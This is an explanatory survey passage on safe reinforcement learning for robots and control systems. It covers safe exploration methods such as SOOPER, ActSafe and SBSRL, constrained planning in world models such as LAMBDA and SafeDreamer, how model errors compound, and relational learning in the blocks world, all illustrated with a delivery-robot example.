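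An agent that starts with no safe policy is more likely to violate its constraints while learning. On the pushing and circling tasks in *CRAX*, all four tracked methods noticeably exceeded the limit during training because they first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe. Starting from a competent policy doesn't guarantee safety. *CRAX* also tested training with unconstrained PPO for the first half and a constrained method for the second. On the hardest version of a robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS was still over the limit at the end. The helicopter teachers helped because they already flew without crashing, and RL-SGF's guarantee also requires a policy that is safe or nearly safe.

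A stricter requirement is that the agent never take a fatal action. A policy that stays within its cost budget can still take one, and its weights don't give the agent a way to predict this beforehand. To prevent it, the agent needs something besides the policy network, such as a cost critic or a model that predicts the action's effects.

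## Exploring safely to learn a model of the environment

An agent can use a model to predict that an action is fatal only if the model is accurate in the states where that action is fatal. To make it accurate there, the agent normally has to collect data in those states before it knows what is dangerous. The delivery robot avoided this problem because the platform had other wet tiles, where slipping did no harm. An agent that has no safe place to learn about a danger needs some initial knowledge and a way to extend it without taking fatal risks.

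### R-max and untried actions

Standard exploration methods for model-based agents make the problem worse. In R-max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, the agent assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the method as adding a bonus, equal to the highest possible reward, to every transition the agent doesn't yet know well. The agent plans with this altered model, so it seeks out whatever it knows least about. An untried action either yields a high reward or teaches the agent not to repeat it.

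Suppose the delivery robot considers a transition well known after 384 tries, the number it needed to estimate the fall rate to within 0.03. R-max would send it across the wet tile 384 times, and it would fall about 38 times. R-max would also have it drive straight off the platform 384 times, because that action is untried too, and it would fall every time.

R-max and similar methods are guaranteed to learn efficiently if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. These guarantees don't apply to flying a helicopter, because a crashed helicopter can't get back into the air by itself. A single optimistic guess can cause a crash that prevents any further learning.

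### Learning the model from a teacher

Abbeel and Ng, in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), dropped deliberate exploration altogether. A teacher, such as a human helicopter pilot, first performs the task several times. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to all the data collected so far.
2. Compute the best policy for that model.
3. Run the policy on the real system and record what happens.
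4. Stop if the policy does about as well as the teacher, and otherwise return to step 1.

The teacher's data make the model accurate along the teacher's path, so the model predicts the teacher's return correctly. The agent's policy is the best one in the model, so its predicted return is at least as high. If its real return is lower than the teacher's, the model must have been wrong about something the new policy encountered, and the new data help correct that error. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds in which the policy falls short of the teacher grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

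Some of those rounds can still end in a crash. Suppose the teacher always takes the long route, and the model, which has no data on wet tiles, predicts a return of 10 for the short one. If the true fall rate is 0.3, the short route's expected return is only 7, and the robot has to fall several times before it goes back to the long route. If the fall rate is 0.1, the expected return is 9, which is better than the teacher's, so the algorithm stops and the robot keeps falling on one delivery in ten. The proof bounds the shortfall in return, so it limits harm only to the extent that harm lowers the return.

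### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only where it can probably return. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get back to its starting state with probability at least δ. Their example is a novice helicopter pilot, who lifts off briefly and stays low enough to land safely at any moment.

Checking this condition requires a model of the way back, which may lead through places the agent has never seen. The agent therefore starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it after each observation. It can't check the condition on the average of those models, because averaging treats uncertainty about the model as randomness in the environment. Suppose a rover's only way back crosses an unseen square with five equally likely heights, one of them too high to climb. The probability that the rover can return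 is 0.8. In the average model, every attempt at the climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get back. But the square's actual height doesn't change between attempts, so retrying doesn't help.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that checking δ-safety exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their practical method uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. For the unseen square, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The average model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the estimated chance of return drops from 1 to 0.6, safely below the true 0.8. With these penalties, the agent only has to solve two standard planning problems, first finding the best way back from every state and then the most informative outward policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above δ.

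The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover, using terrain heights from satellite images of a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily become trapped in a crater. It measured the height of distant ground, with accuracy falling as distance increased. The table gives the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain, after 15,000 steps.

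| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Ordinary exploration did worst because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A safety requirement can therefore help an agent learn more when mistakes are permanent, although requiring a 0.98 chance of return under the plain average model did just as badly as ordinary exploration.

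The 0.98 requirement is weaker than it looks because it applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. The algorithm plans again after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home. If 50 plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of all of them going well would be about 36%. The rover also depended heavily on remote sensing to detect that a slope was too steep before going down it. A robot that can detect a slippery tile only by driving onto it gets no such warning.

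### Growing a region known to be safe

A Gaussian process can provide a warning of danger without a camera, by assuming that similar states behave similarly. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies this to a rover on an unknown map. Its method gradually expands a known safe region, as SafeOpt does, but also requires that the rover be able to return. It needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, but assumes that the number of states is finite and that actions have deterministic results.

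Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues extended the approach to continuous systems in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their agent learns the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process and checks safety with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If every step from a state where the function is below some threshold lowers its value, an agent that starts below the threshold stays below it and moves towards the target.

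For example, a robot might have to follow the centre line of the platform, with its distance from the line as the Lyapunov function. Within 1 metre of the line, the model predicts that the robot's next distance will be between 0.6 and 0.9 times its current one. The distance shrinks even in the worst case, so this strip is safe. Between 1 and 1.2 metres, the predicted range is 0.8 to 1.1, so the robot might drift outwards. It therefore stays inside the strip and collects data where the model's predictions are least certain, which is often near the boundary. If the data narrow the range for the area just outside the strip to between 0.85 and 0.95, the safe strip expands to 1.2 metres.

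Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method to train a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during training. The method is difficult to apply to larger problems. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that it requires a manual reset at every time step and a grid over the state space to compute the safe region. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid for a pendulum with two state variables has 10,000 points, while the grid for a robot with ten has 10²⁰.

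### SOOPER: a conservative policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly. It lets a second policy explore for as long as the prior policy could still take over without exceeding the budget. It does this without computing a safe region. The prior policy may come from a simulator or recorded data.

To predict what could happen, SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models. For each state and action, the learned model gives a best guess μ of the next state and an uncertainty σ. A model f is plausible if

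|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a) for every state and action,

where β sets the level of confidence. If the best guess for the robot's next position is 2 metres, σ is 0.1 and β is 2, any model that predicts between 1.8 and 2.2 metres is plausible there. A model must also have been plausible in every earlier episode, so the set can only shrink.

The agent would like to know the highest cost that any plausible model predicts, but searching the whole set for it takes too much computation. SOOPER instead simulates with the best guess and adds a charge for uncertainty to every step's cost:

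Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + k σ(sₜ, aₜ))]

The sum starts with the exploring policy's proposed action and continues with the prior policy's actions. If the weight k is large enough, Q is at least the cost under the worst plausible model.

At every step, the agent adds Q, discounted to the start of the episode, to the cost it has already incurred. If the total is below the budget d, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode. Suppose, without discounting, that the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. The best-guess model predicts a further cost of 2, and the penalty for uncertainty is 3, so Q is 5. The total is 11, and the agent switches. If later data reduce the penalty to 1, the total in the same situation is 9 and the agent may continue.

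This rule can be stricter than a limit on average cost. Whenever the delivery robot is about to cross the wet tile, the predicted cost is at least 0.1, twice the budget. SOOPER would therefore always use the long route, even with a perfect model, and lose 0.5 per delivery compared with the best policy that the average limit permits.

#### Training that ends at the switch

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where falls do no harm. The simulated episode ends whenever the switching rule would bring in the prior policy, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. If the agent can earn more by staying within the limit, it learns to avoid the switch. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem because the problem no longer has a cost constraint or a Lagrange multiplier.

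The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This resembles R-max, but on the real system the switching rule limits how far the agent can follow the bonus. The data it collects shrink the set of plausible models and lower the penalties, so the exploring policy can do more before a switch. Without the bonus, an agent might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

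#### What the theorems require

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The environment adds independent Gaussian noise of constant variance to each next state.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, and the designer knows limits on how fast they change and on how complicated the dynamics are.
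- The model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics remain in the set of plausible models throughout training.
- The prior policy meets the budget from the starting states under every model that is plausible at the outset.

The fourth assumption also requires that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is a strong condition, because the exploring policy may leave the agent in states that the prior policy would never enter.

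A second theorem bounds the total return that SOOPER loses over N episodes compared with the best permitted policy. This loss is at most proportional to Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much information about the dynamics the agent could gain from its data. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. The delivery robot would lose 0.5 on every delivery, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes Gaussian noise around a smooth prediction. A fall doesn't fit that assumption.

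The weight k that the safety proof requires can be enormous. The formula is

k = C γ(1 + √n) β / ((1 − γ) σ₀),

where C is at least the largest cost per step, n is the number of state variables and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ₀ = 0.1, k is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the predicted cost, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. The agent would switch at once and learn nothing beyond the prior policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat k as an adjustable setting, and they estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. The theorem therefore explains the design, but it doesn't certify the networks they tested.

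#### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong physics, then continued training under the correct physics. For a cart that has to swing up a pole, for example, the two versions differed in pole length and motor strength. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, with a Lagrangian method, and with SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also switches to a backup policy. Each method started from the same prior policy and ran with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and none of the other methods that stayed within the limit clearly outperformed it. It also met the limit when the cart's controller received only 64-by-64-pixel images, and when the prior policy for a navigation task was learned from 2 million recorded transitions.

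The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car's reward rose to about twice the prior policy's while its measured cost stayed within the limit. In a further test, the prior policy came from 25,000 transitions recorded on the real car, about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved without exceeding the limit.

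The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a hard collision counted for more than a light touch. The car could therefore have touched tyres and still stayed within the limit.

The cart and race car experiments also show why simulated episodes should end when control switches to the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues let the episodes continue, the exploring policy received no training signal that it was triggering the prior policy. It kept proposing costly behaviour and failed to reach the best safe performance.

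### ActSafe and Sampling-Based Safe RL

SOOPER explores while it learns the task, whereas *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explores first. Its agent starts with a set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy it expects to encounter the most model uncertainty. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies meet the budget under every plausible model and join the set. After these episodes, the agent looks for the policy in the set with the highest return.

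As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach by expanding the set of policies known to be safe. If a better policy lies beyond a gap of unsafe ones, the agent will never find it. The first phase can also be very long. The formula for its length contains the sixth power of the number of steps per episode, so doubling the number of steps multiplies that term by 64. The agent may perform the task badly during this phase, and the guarantee does not count the return lost while learning, as SOOPER's second theorem does.

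In tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes. A version that relied on the best-guess model incurred some but reached a higher reward.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles the set of plausible models more directly. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws several complete models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in each. If one sampled model is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe on that system. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the sampled models to keep them within the range that the data allow.

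The number of samples that guarantees a close one is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is again the number of state variables and B limits how far the true dynamics can be from the designer's initial model. φ depends on how close the match must be: a random function drawn from the Gaussian process stays that close to zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ). If n is 4, B is 2, this probability is 5% and δ is also 5%, M is about 1.4 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. As with SOOPER's k, the setting that the proof requires is far from one that anybody would use.

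SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a constraint that the policy must encounter at least a set amount of model uncertainty in each episode. If the policy with the highest return already does so, the agent runs it unchanged. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, there is little left to learn and exploration stops. On the pendulum, SBSRL approached the best policy faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. Vignola and colleagues also trained a race car, starting from recorded drives. In three repetitions, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average cost prediction incurred higher costs.

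Krause and As co-wrote all three papers, so this evidence comes largely from one group. Each paper's own method does best in its comparisons.

### How much the starting knowledge contributes

All three algorithms start from a policy that their proofs assume is safe. An agent that only ever ran this policy would stay within the budget without learning anything, just as a delivery robot that always takes the long route never falls. The agent uses the model to improve on the starting policy and to determine how far it can depart from it, so the safety of everything it tries afterwards depends on the model as well as on that assumption.

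The experiments partly separate the two contributions. In the tests of ActSafe and SBSRL, the versions that ignored model uncertainty had the same starting knowledge as the full algorithms but still exceeded the limit. A safe start is therefore not enough once the agent begins to explore. Wendl and colleagues also changed SOOPER to train its exploring policy with CRPO inside the learned model, while keeping the switching rule. The agent remained safe but learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. SOOPER's safety thus comes from the prior policy and the uncertainty-adjusted check, and does not depend on how the exploring policy is trained.

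A cautious prior policy can also make up for some errors in the assumptions. Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies without disturbances, then added random ones to the actions, up to an eighth of the full action range in either direction. SOOPER still met the limits, and they attribute this to the prior policies being conservative enough.

The prior policy also affects how fast the agent learns. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal. Policies trained from scratch didn't learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup policy. An agent that started from the old task's policy and used simple braking as its backup was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

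Part of what the model seems to contribute is also starting knowledge. Before the agent has any data, the set of plausible models reflects the designer's beliefs about how smooth and how complicated the dynamics are. If those beliefs rule out a sudden jump in the slip rate at the platform's edge, no plausible model includes the sloping edge tile. More crossings in the middle of the platform then make the robot more confident about the edge without making it any safer there.

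Someone also has to produce the starting knowledge, and doing so sometimes causes harm. In their tests of ActSafe with camera images, As and colleagues write that ensuring safety with a randomly initialised neural network is impractical without prior knowledge. They therefore let every algorithm first collect data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. These steps made up less than 5% of the training data and were meant to represent a period of supervised practice. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, but this comparison leaves out violations during the first 200,000 steps.

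## Planning and training inside a learned model

An agent can use a learned model for safety in two ways. In predictive control, it simulates many plans at every step and acts on the best one. It can instead train a policy on simulated episodes and then act without simulating. Either way, it can cause real harm if the model wrongly predicts that an action is safe.

### Predictive control

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, describe a system that includes a predictive controller for robots with cameras. At each time step, the controller goes through the following procedure:

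1. Draw 500 random sequences of actions, each 15 steps long.
2. Simulate each sequence in the model and add up the predicted rewards and costs.
3. Discard the sequences whose predicted cost is too high.
4. Pick the sequences with the highest predicted returns among the rest, and draw new sequences that resemble them.
5. After six rounds, draw one sequence from the final distribution and execute its first action.

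The robot then observes the result and starts again. If too few sequences pass the cost test, the controller picks those with the lowest predicted cost, whatever their return.

The controller scales up the predicted cost of a 15-step plan to compare it with the budget for a whole episode. Suppose a delivery takes 40 steps and has a budget of 0.05. A predicted cost of 0.01 over 15 steps scales up to 0.027, which is within the budget. A plan that crosses the wet tile has a predicted cost of 0.1, which scales up to 0.27, so the controller always rejects it and, like SOOPER, sends the delivery robot along the long route.

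The controller also can't account for hazards beyond its horizon. If the wet tile is 20 steps away, no simulated sequence reaches it, and the robot may start along the short route. A slow robot only loses time by turning back when the tile comes within range, but a robot that needs 20 steps to stop can't stop before reaching it.

A perfect model doesn't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues also tested a controller that planned 15 steps ahead with the exact simulator. It struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. A cost critic lets the controller add an estimate of the harm that follows the last simulated step.

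### LAMBDA: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Simulating hundreds of sequences before every action may take too long for a robot that must act quickly. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) presents LAMBDA, an algorithm that does the simulation during training instead. LAMBDA learns a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. It then trains a policy on sequences that the world model generates.

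LAMBDA keeps a distribution over possible models rather than a single one. For each policy update, it draws five models from this distribution and simulates the current policy for 15 steps in each, starting from states that the robot has really visited. A reward critic and a cost critic estimate what happens later. LAMBDA then solves

maximise the highest of R₁(π), …, R₅(π), subject to the highest of C₁(π), …, C₅(π) being at most d,

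where Rⱼ and Cⱼ are the expected return and cost that model j predicts. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. The optimistic return encourages the agent to try behaviour that might pay off, and the pessimistic cost discourages behaviour that might be dangerous.

Suppose the five models put the fall rate on the wet tile at 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14. LAMBDA takes the return from the model with the lowest rate, where the short route returns 9.4, and the cost from the model with the highest rate. At a fall rate of 0.14, the budget allows the short route on 36% of deliveries. If the true rate is 0.1, the robot earns 8.36 on average instead of 8.5. This caution isn't always enough, because the true rate will be higher than all five sampled rates one time in six, even if the distribution describes the uncertainty correctly.

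As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. It trained for one or two million steps per task, while the model-free methods trained for 10 million, or 100 million for a four-legged robot. LAMBDA was the only method to meet the limit on all six tasks after training. The table compares its final cost with its average cost per 1,000-step episode over all of training.

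| Task | Final cost | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 11.2 | 34 |
| The same with more hazards | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, reaching goals | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 21.4 | 17 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, reaching goals | 11.4 | 46 |

On five of the six tasks, the average cost during training exceeded the limit. Yarden As and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBDA meets the constraints only at the end of training, and they leave safety during training as an open question. On the pushing task, where the average stayed below the limit, the robot never learned to push the box to the goal. The box hid the goal from the robot's camera, and LAMBDA solved the task when the researchers made the box partly transparent.

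LAMBDA needs little real data because it uses its model heavily. For every real episode of 1,000 steps, it trains on 12 million simulated steps, or 12,000 for each real step. The point robot would take about half an hour to collect a million steps in real life, but the training computation takes about 18 hours.

Three further experiments tested parts of LAMBDA's design. When As and colleagues removed the cost penalty, the agent earned no more reward on three of the tasks, so acting safely there sacrificed little or no reward. When they averaged the five models instead of taking the extremes, the agent was less safe and earned less reward. That test changed the optimism and the pessimism together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. They also gave LAMBDA's world model to a predictive controller without critics, which did considerably worse than LAMBDA. The trained policy would turn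 on the spot until it could see the goal, while the controller often failed to find it.

### SafeDreamer: one world model, three ways to use it

SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a later world-model system that doesn't consider safety. Huang and colleagues added a network that predicts the cost of each state, together with a cost critic. They tried the resulting model in three ways:

- The planning version uses the predictive controller described above.
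- The second version adds a Lagrange multiplier to the controller. It ranks the sequences that pass the cost test by return minus λ times long-term cost, which includes the cost critic's estimate.
- The third version trains a policy on simulated sequences of 15 steps, as LAMBDA does, and penalises cost with a multiplier.

The planning version earned more reward than the trained policy among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements as it acted. The trained policy did better at pushing a box. The robot pushed best by wedging its front into a gap in the box, but the planning controllers rarely found this technique within their limited search.

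Huang and colleagues aimed for almost no cost, but set the limit at 2 rather than 0 for tasks with camera images. Their cost network predicts a tiny positive cost even in completely safe states, so with a limit of 0 the controller might reject every plan. On five such tasks, SafeDreamer's trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Both had a limit of 2, but LAMBDA's developers had designed their experiments around a limit of 25, so the comparison may favour SafeDreamer.

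SafeDreamer had much lower costs than DreamerV3 in two driving tasks, but it also earned less reward. In a racing game where every step with a skidding wheel had a cost of 1, SafeDreamer's trained policy had a cost of 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and its reward was only 1.5% lower (763 instead of 775). On a simulated racetrack with barriers, its cost was 0.43 instead of 56, but its reward was 21% lower (25.3 instead of 32.2).

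### How a small error grows

In a simulation, each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose the delivery robot drives along the platform 1 metre from the edge, in steps of 10 centimetres. Its uneven wheels turn it 1 degree towards the edge with each step. The model doesn't account for this turn and predicts a straight line.

| Steps simulated | Error in direction | Error in distance from the edge |
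|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1° | 0.2 cm |
| 15 | 15° | 21 cm |
| 30 | 30° | 79 cm |
| 40 | 40° | 137 cm |

After one step the prediction is off by less than 2 millimetres, which would be excellent by most tests of accuracy. By the 34th step the real robot has gone over the edge, while the simulated one is still a metre away from it. Doubling the simulation from 15 to 30 steps nearly quadruples the error.

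Errors grow even faster in an unstable system, such as a balanced pole. If the system magnifies the existing error by 10% at each step and the model adds another millimetre, the total error is about 3 centimetres after 15 steps, 44 centimetres after 40 and 3 metres after 60.

A predictive controller starts each simulation from the robot's latest observations, so the model's errors matter only within the planning horizon and don't carry over from one plan to the next. A policy trained in the model also acts on real observations, but it may have wrongly learned from long simulations that driving along the edge is safe.

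### Why optimisation finds the errors

A learned model can be unsafe to plan with even if it correctly identifies nearly every dangerous plan. The agent searches for plans with a high return and a low predicted cost, and this search favors the dangerous plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

Suppose a controller considers 500 plans, with a cost limit of 0.05. Of these, 450 take shortcuts and have a true cost of 0.1 and a return of 9. The other 50 are safe and have a return of 8. The model's cost estimates are correct on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 0.03. About 5% of the dangerous plans, or about 21, will then have estimated costs within the limit. Because the controller picks the plan with the highest return among those that appear safe, it will almost certainly pick a dangerous one.

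Searching more plans makes it more likely that a dangerous one passes as safe. With ten dangerous plans, the chance that at least one passes is 39%, and with 100 it is over 99%. These figures assume independent errors, which is a simplification because similar plans usually have similar errors, but training a policy in the model also involves an enormous search. As and colleagues describe this as the policy overfitting to the model's inaccuracies.

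A model's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for the plans the agent selects. They also cite experiments in which better one-step predictions did not reliably improve control.

A Lagrange multiplier doesn't necessarily correct errors in the model's cost predictions. When SafeDreamer trains a policy, it updates the multiplier using the cost that the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts no cost, the multiplier falls to zero, even if the real robot keeps having accidents. SafeDreamer's second version uses the real cost of each episode instead, so the multiplier reacts to accidents, but only after they happen. New data can also correct the model after an accident. Some algorithms are designed to collect those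 data without an accident. For example, Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER limits what the agent may do on the real system.

### What the remedies cost

Short simulations limit how far errors can grow. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both stop after 15 predictions and use critics to estimate what happens afterward. But the critics learn from the same model and can repeat its errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulation short enough to be accurate gives the agent no direct information about harm that happens later.

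Another remedy is to compare several models, often an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data. The agent can then plan with the model that predicts the worst outcome, as LAMBDA does with its five sampled models. Using several models multiplies the computation, and the remedy fails when they all make the same mistake.

An uncertainty penalty can apply to the predicted cost, as in SOOPER, or to the reward. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data, subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from every simulated reward. Either penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is realistic. Wang and colleagues note that COMBO, a later method, was developed because such estimates were sometimes unreliable enough to harm performance. COMBO instead lowers the estimated value of simulated situations that don't resemble the recorded data.

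Designers can also tighten the constraint by training against a reduced budget, as SBSRL does. This is the simplest remedy, but they have to guess how much to reduce the budget.

The delivery robot example shows the drawbacks of these forms of caution. The table applies when the true fall rate is 0.1 and the robot's best estimate is correct.

| Method | Share of short routes | Expected return | Highest fall rate at which the robot stays within budget |
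|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate of 0.1 | 50% | 8.50 | 0.10 |
| Reduce the budget from 0.05 to 0.04 | 40% | 8.40 | 0.125 |
| Add two standard errors, after 384 crossings | 38% | 8.38 | 0.13 |
| Use the most pessimistic of the five models | 36% | 8.36 | 0.14 |
| Add two standard errors, after 38 crossings | 25% | 8.25 | 0.197 |

An uncertainty penalty sacrifices less performance as data accumulate, while a fixed margin always sacrifices the same amount. But as the penalty shrinks, it gives less protection against the sloping edge tile. If that tile's true fall rate is 0.2, the robot exceeds its budget only slightly after 38 crossings of flat tiles, but by about half after 384.

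### Violations that remain when the model is correct

Some violations come from chance rather than from errors in the model. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) measured these violations separately by giving a predictive controller the exact equations of a simple system. The system's two state variables each had to stay between −3 and 3 despite random disturbances.

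The controller simulates only one step, under 32 randomly drawn disturbances. It looks for an action that, in all 32 outcomes, uses up at most a set share of the remaining distance to each limit. With a share of 70%, for example, a robot 1 metre from the edge must still be at least 0.3 metres away after the next step. If no action satisfies this rule, the controller may break it at a heavy penalty. Q-learning adjusts the shares and learns a function that estimates the costs beyond the simulated step.

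The controller violated a limit 0.094% of the time during 1,000 training episodes, repeated with ten random seeds, and 0.084% of the time after training. A controller that didn't learn and simulated 12 steps ahead violated a limit 0.1% of the time. It performed about equally well but took almost 100 times as long to compute each action. If these rates count time steps, up to 2.8% of the 30-step training episodes contained a violation.

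The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the measured result. With 32 samples, the bound that Airaldi and colleagues use guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of breaking the distance rule at the next step is at most 14%. Reducing that to 0.1% would take about 4,700 samples. The measured rate is lower partly because a step can break the rule and still stay within the limits. A controller with a learned model would have the same chance violations, plus violations caused by errors in its model.

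### Larger world models

Researchers have since applied the same two designs to larger problems. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It runs the policy inside a model that generates video of what the robot would see, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit collisions. The paper acknowledges that errors accumulate over long simulations because the video model builds each prediction on earlier, imperfect ones.

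*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) extends SafeDreamer's cost prediction to teams of agents. The model must also predict how the agents affect one another, and the designer must combine their separate costs into one limit. The paper also raises the question of how to tell whether the model or the multiplier is at fault when a team exceeds its limit.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) train a world model on recorded drives in a racing game. A person then drives inside the model for a few minutes, where crashes do no harm, and afterwards compares pairs of clips. The person can mark a clip as worse because it is unsafe. The researchers train a reward model on these judgements, giving more weight to those that concern safety, and a predictive controller uses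 both models to drive the car. The system has no separate cost limit, so the car can still behave dangerously if the reward model misses a hazard.

A world model can also lose track of a hazard before any planning begins. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose internal state drops an obstacle that has gone out of view, so the model predicts a clear path. A network that compresses images keeps what its training rewards, so it may discard a detail that matters for safety but doesn't affect the reward. Consistent with this concern, Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on the size of its internal state and on training the model to reconstruct what the robot observed.

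Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace a wrong prediction through to the harm it causes. Most of the evidence concerns prediction errors or simulated costs. When a robot collides with something, such evidence often can't show whether the model predicted wrongly, the controller failed to act on a correct warning, or the brakes responded too late.

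## Relational learners and safety rules about objects

A relational learner uses explicit facts about objects. People can read those facts and write safety rules in the same terms, but the learner needs some way to obtain the facts. A world model's internal state is instead a long list of numbers, so people can't directly look up whether it still includes an obstacle that has gone out of view.

### States as sets of facts

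The usual example is the blocks world, where an agent rearranges blocks by moving one at a time. If block a is on block b, and b is on the floor, the state is the set of facts

{clear(a), on(a, b), on(b, floor)}

where clear(a) means that nothing is on top of a. The action move(X, Y) puts a clear block X on Y, which is either another clear block or the floor. Small letters name particular objects, while capital letters are variables that can stand for any object. The pattern {clear(X), on(X, b)} matches this state with X = a. It also matches states in which a different clear block is on b, however many other blocks there are.

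Variables help because the number of states grows very quickly. Five blocks have 501 possible arrangements, and ten have nearly 59 million. Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001), in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of action values with a logical decision tree, which finds the value of an action by asking yes-or-no questions about objects. If the goal is to put a on b and γ is 0.9, part of such a tree might be:

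- Does the action move a onto b? If so, its value is 1.
- If not, does it move to the floor some block X that is the only obstacle on top of a or b? If so, its value is 0.9.

The agent builds the tree from experience. After each episode, it works backwards through the steps, calculates the ordinary Q-learning target for each one, and passes the state, action and target to the tree learner. In an incremental version, each leaf keeps statistics on candidate questions. When one of these questions separates high targets from low ones clearly enough, the leaf splits in two. A question can refer back to a variable from an earlier question if the answer to the earlier one was yes. The learner never undoes a split, so a poor early question stays in the tree.

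### Example runs from a reasonable policy

A tree can generalise only from rewards the agent has received, and an agent acting randomly in the blocks world may receive none. Driessens and Džeroski (2004) addressed this problem in *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning*, the only relational entry in García and Fernández's table. Their agent received a reward of 1 if it reached the goal in the fewest possible moves, and 0 otherwise.

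When the goal is to put all ten blocks on the floor, only one of the 59 million states satisfies it. One move away from that state, the agent has 73 possible moves, and only moving the top block of the one remaining stack to the floor reaches the goal. The other 72 moves each put one of the nine clear blocks onto one of the other eight.

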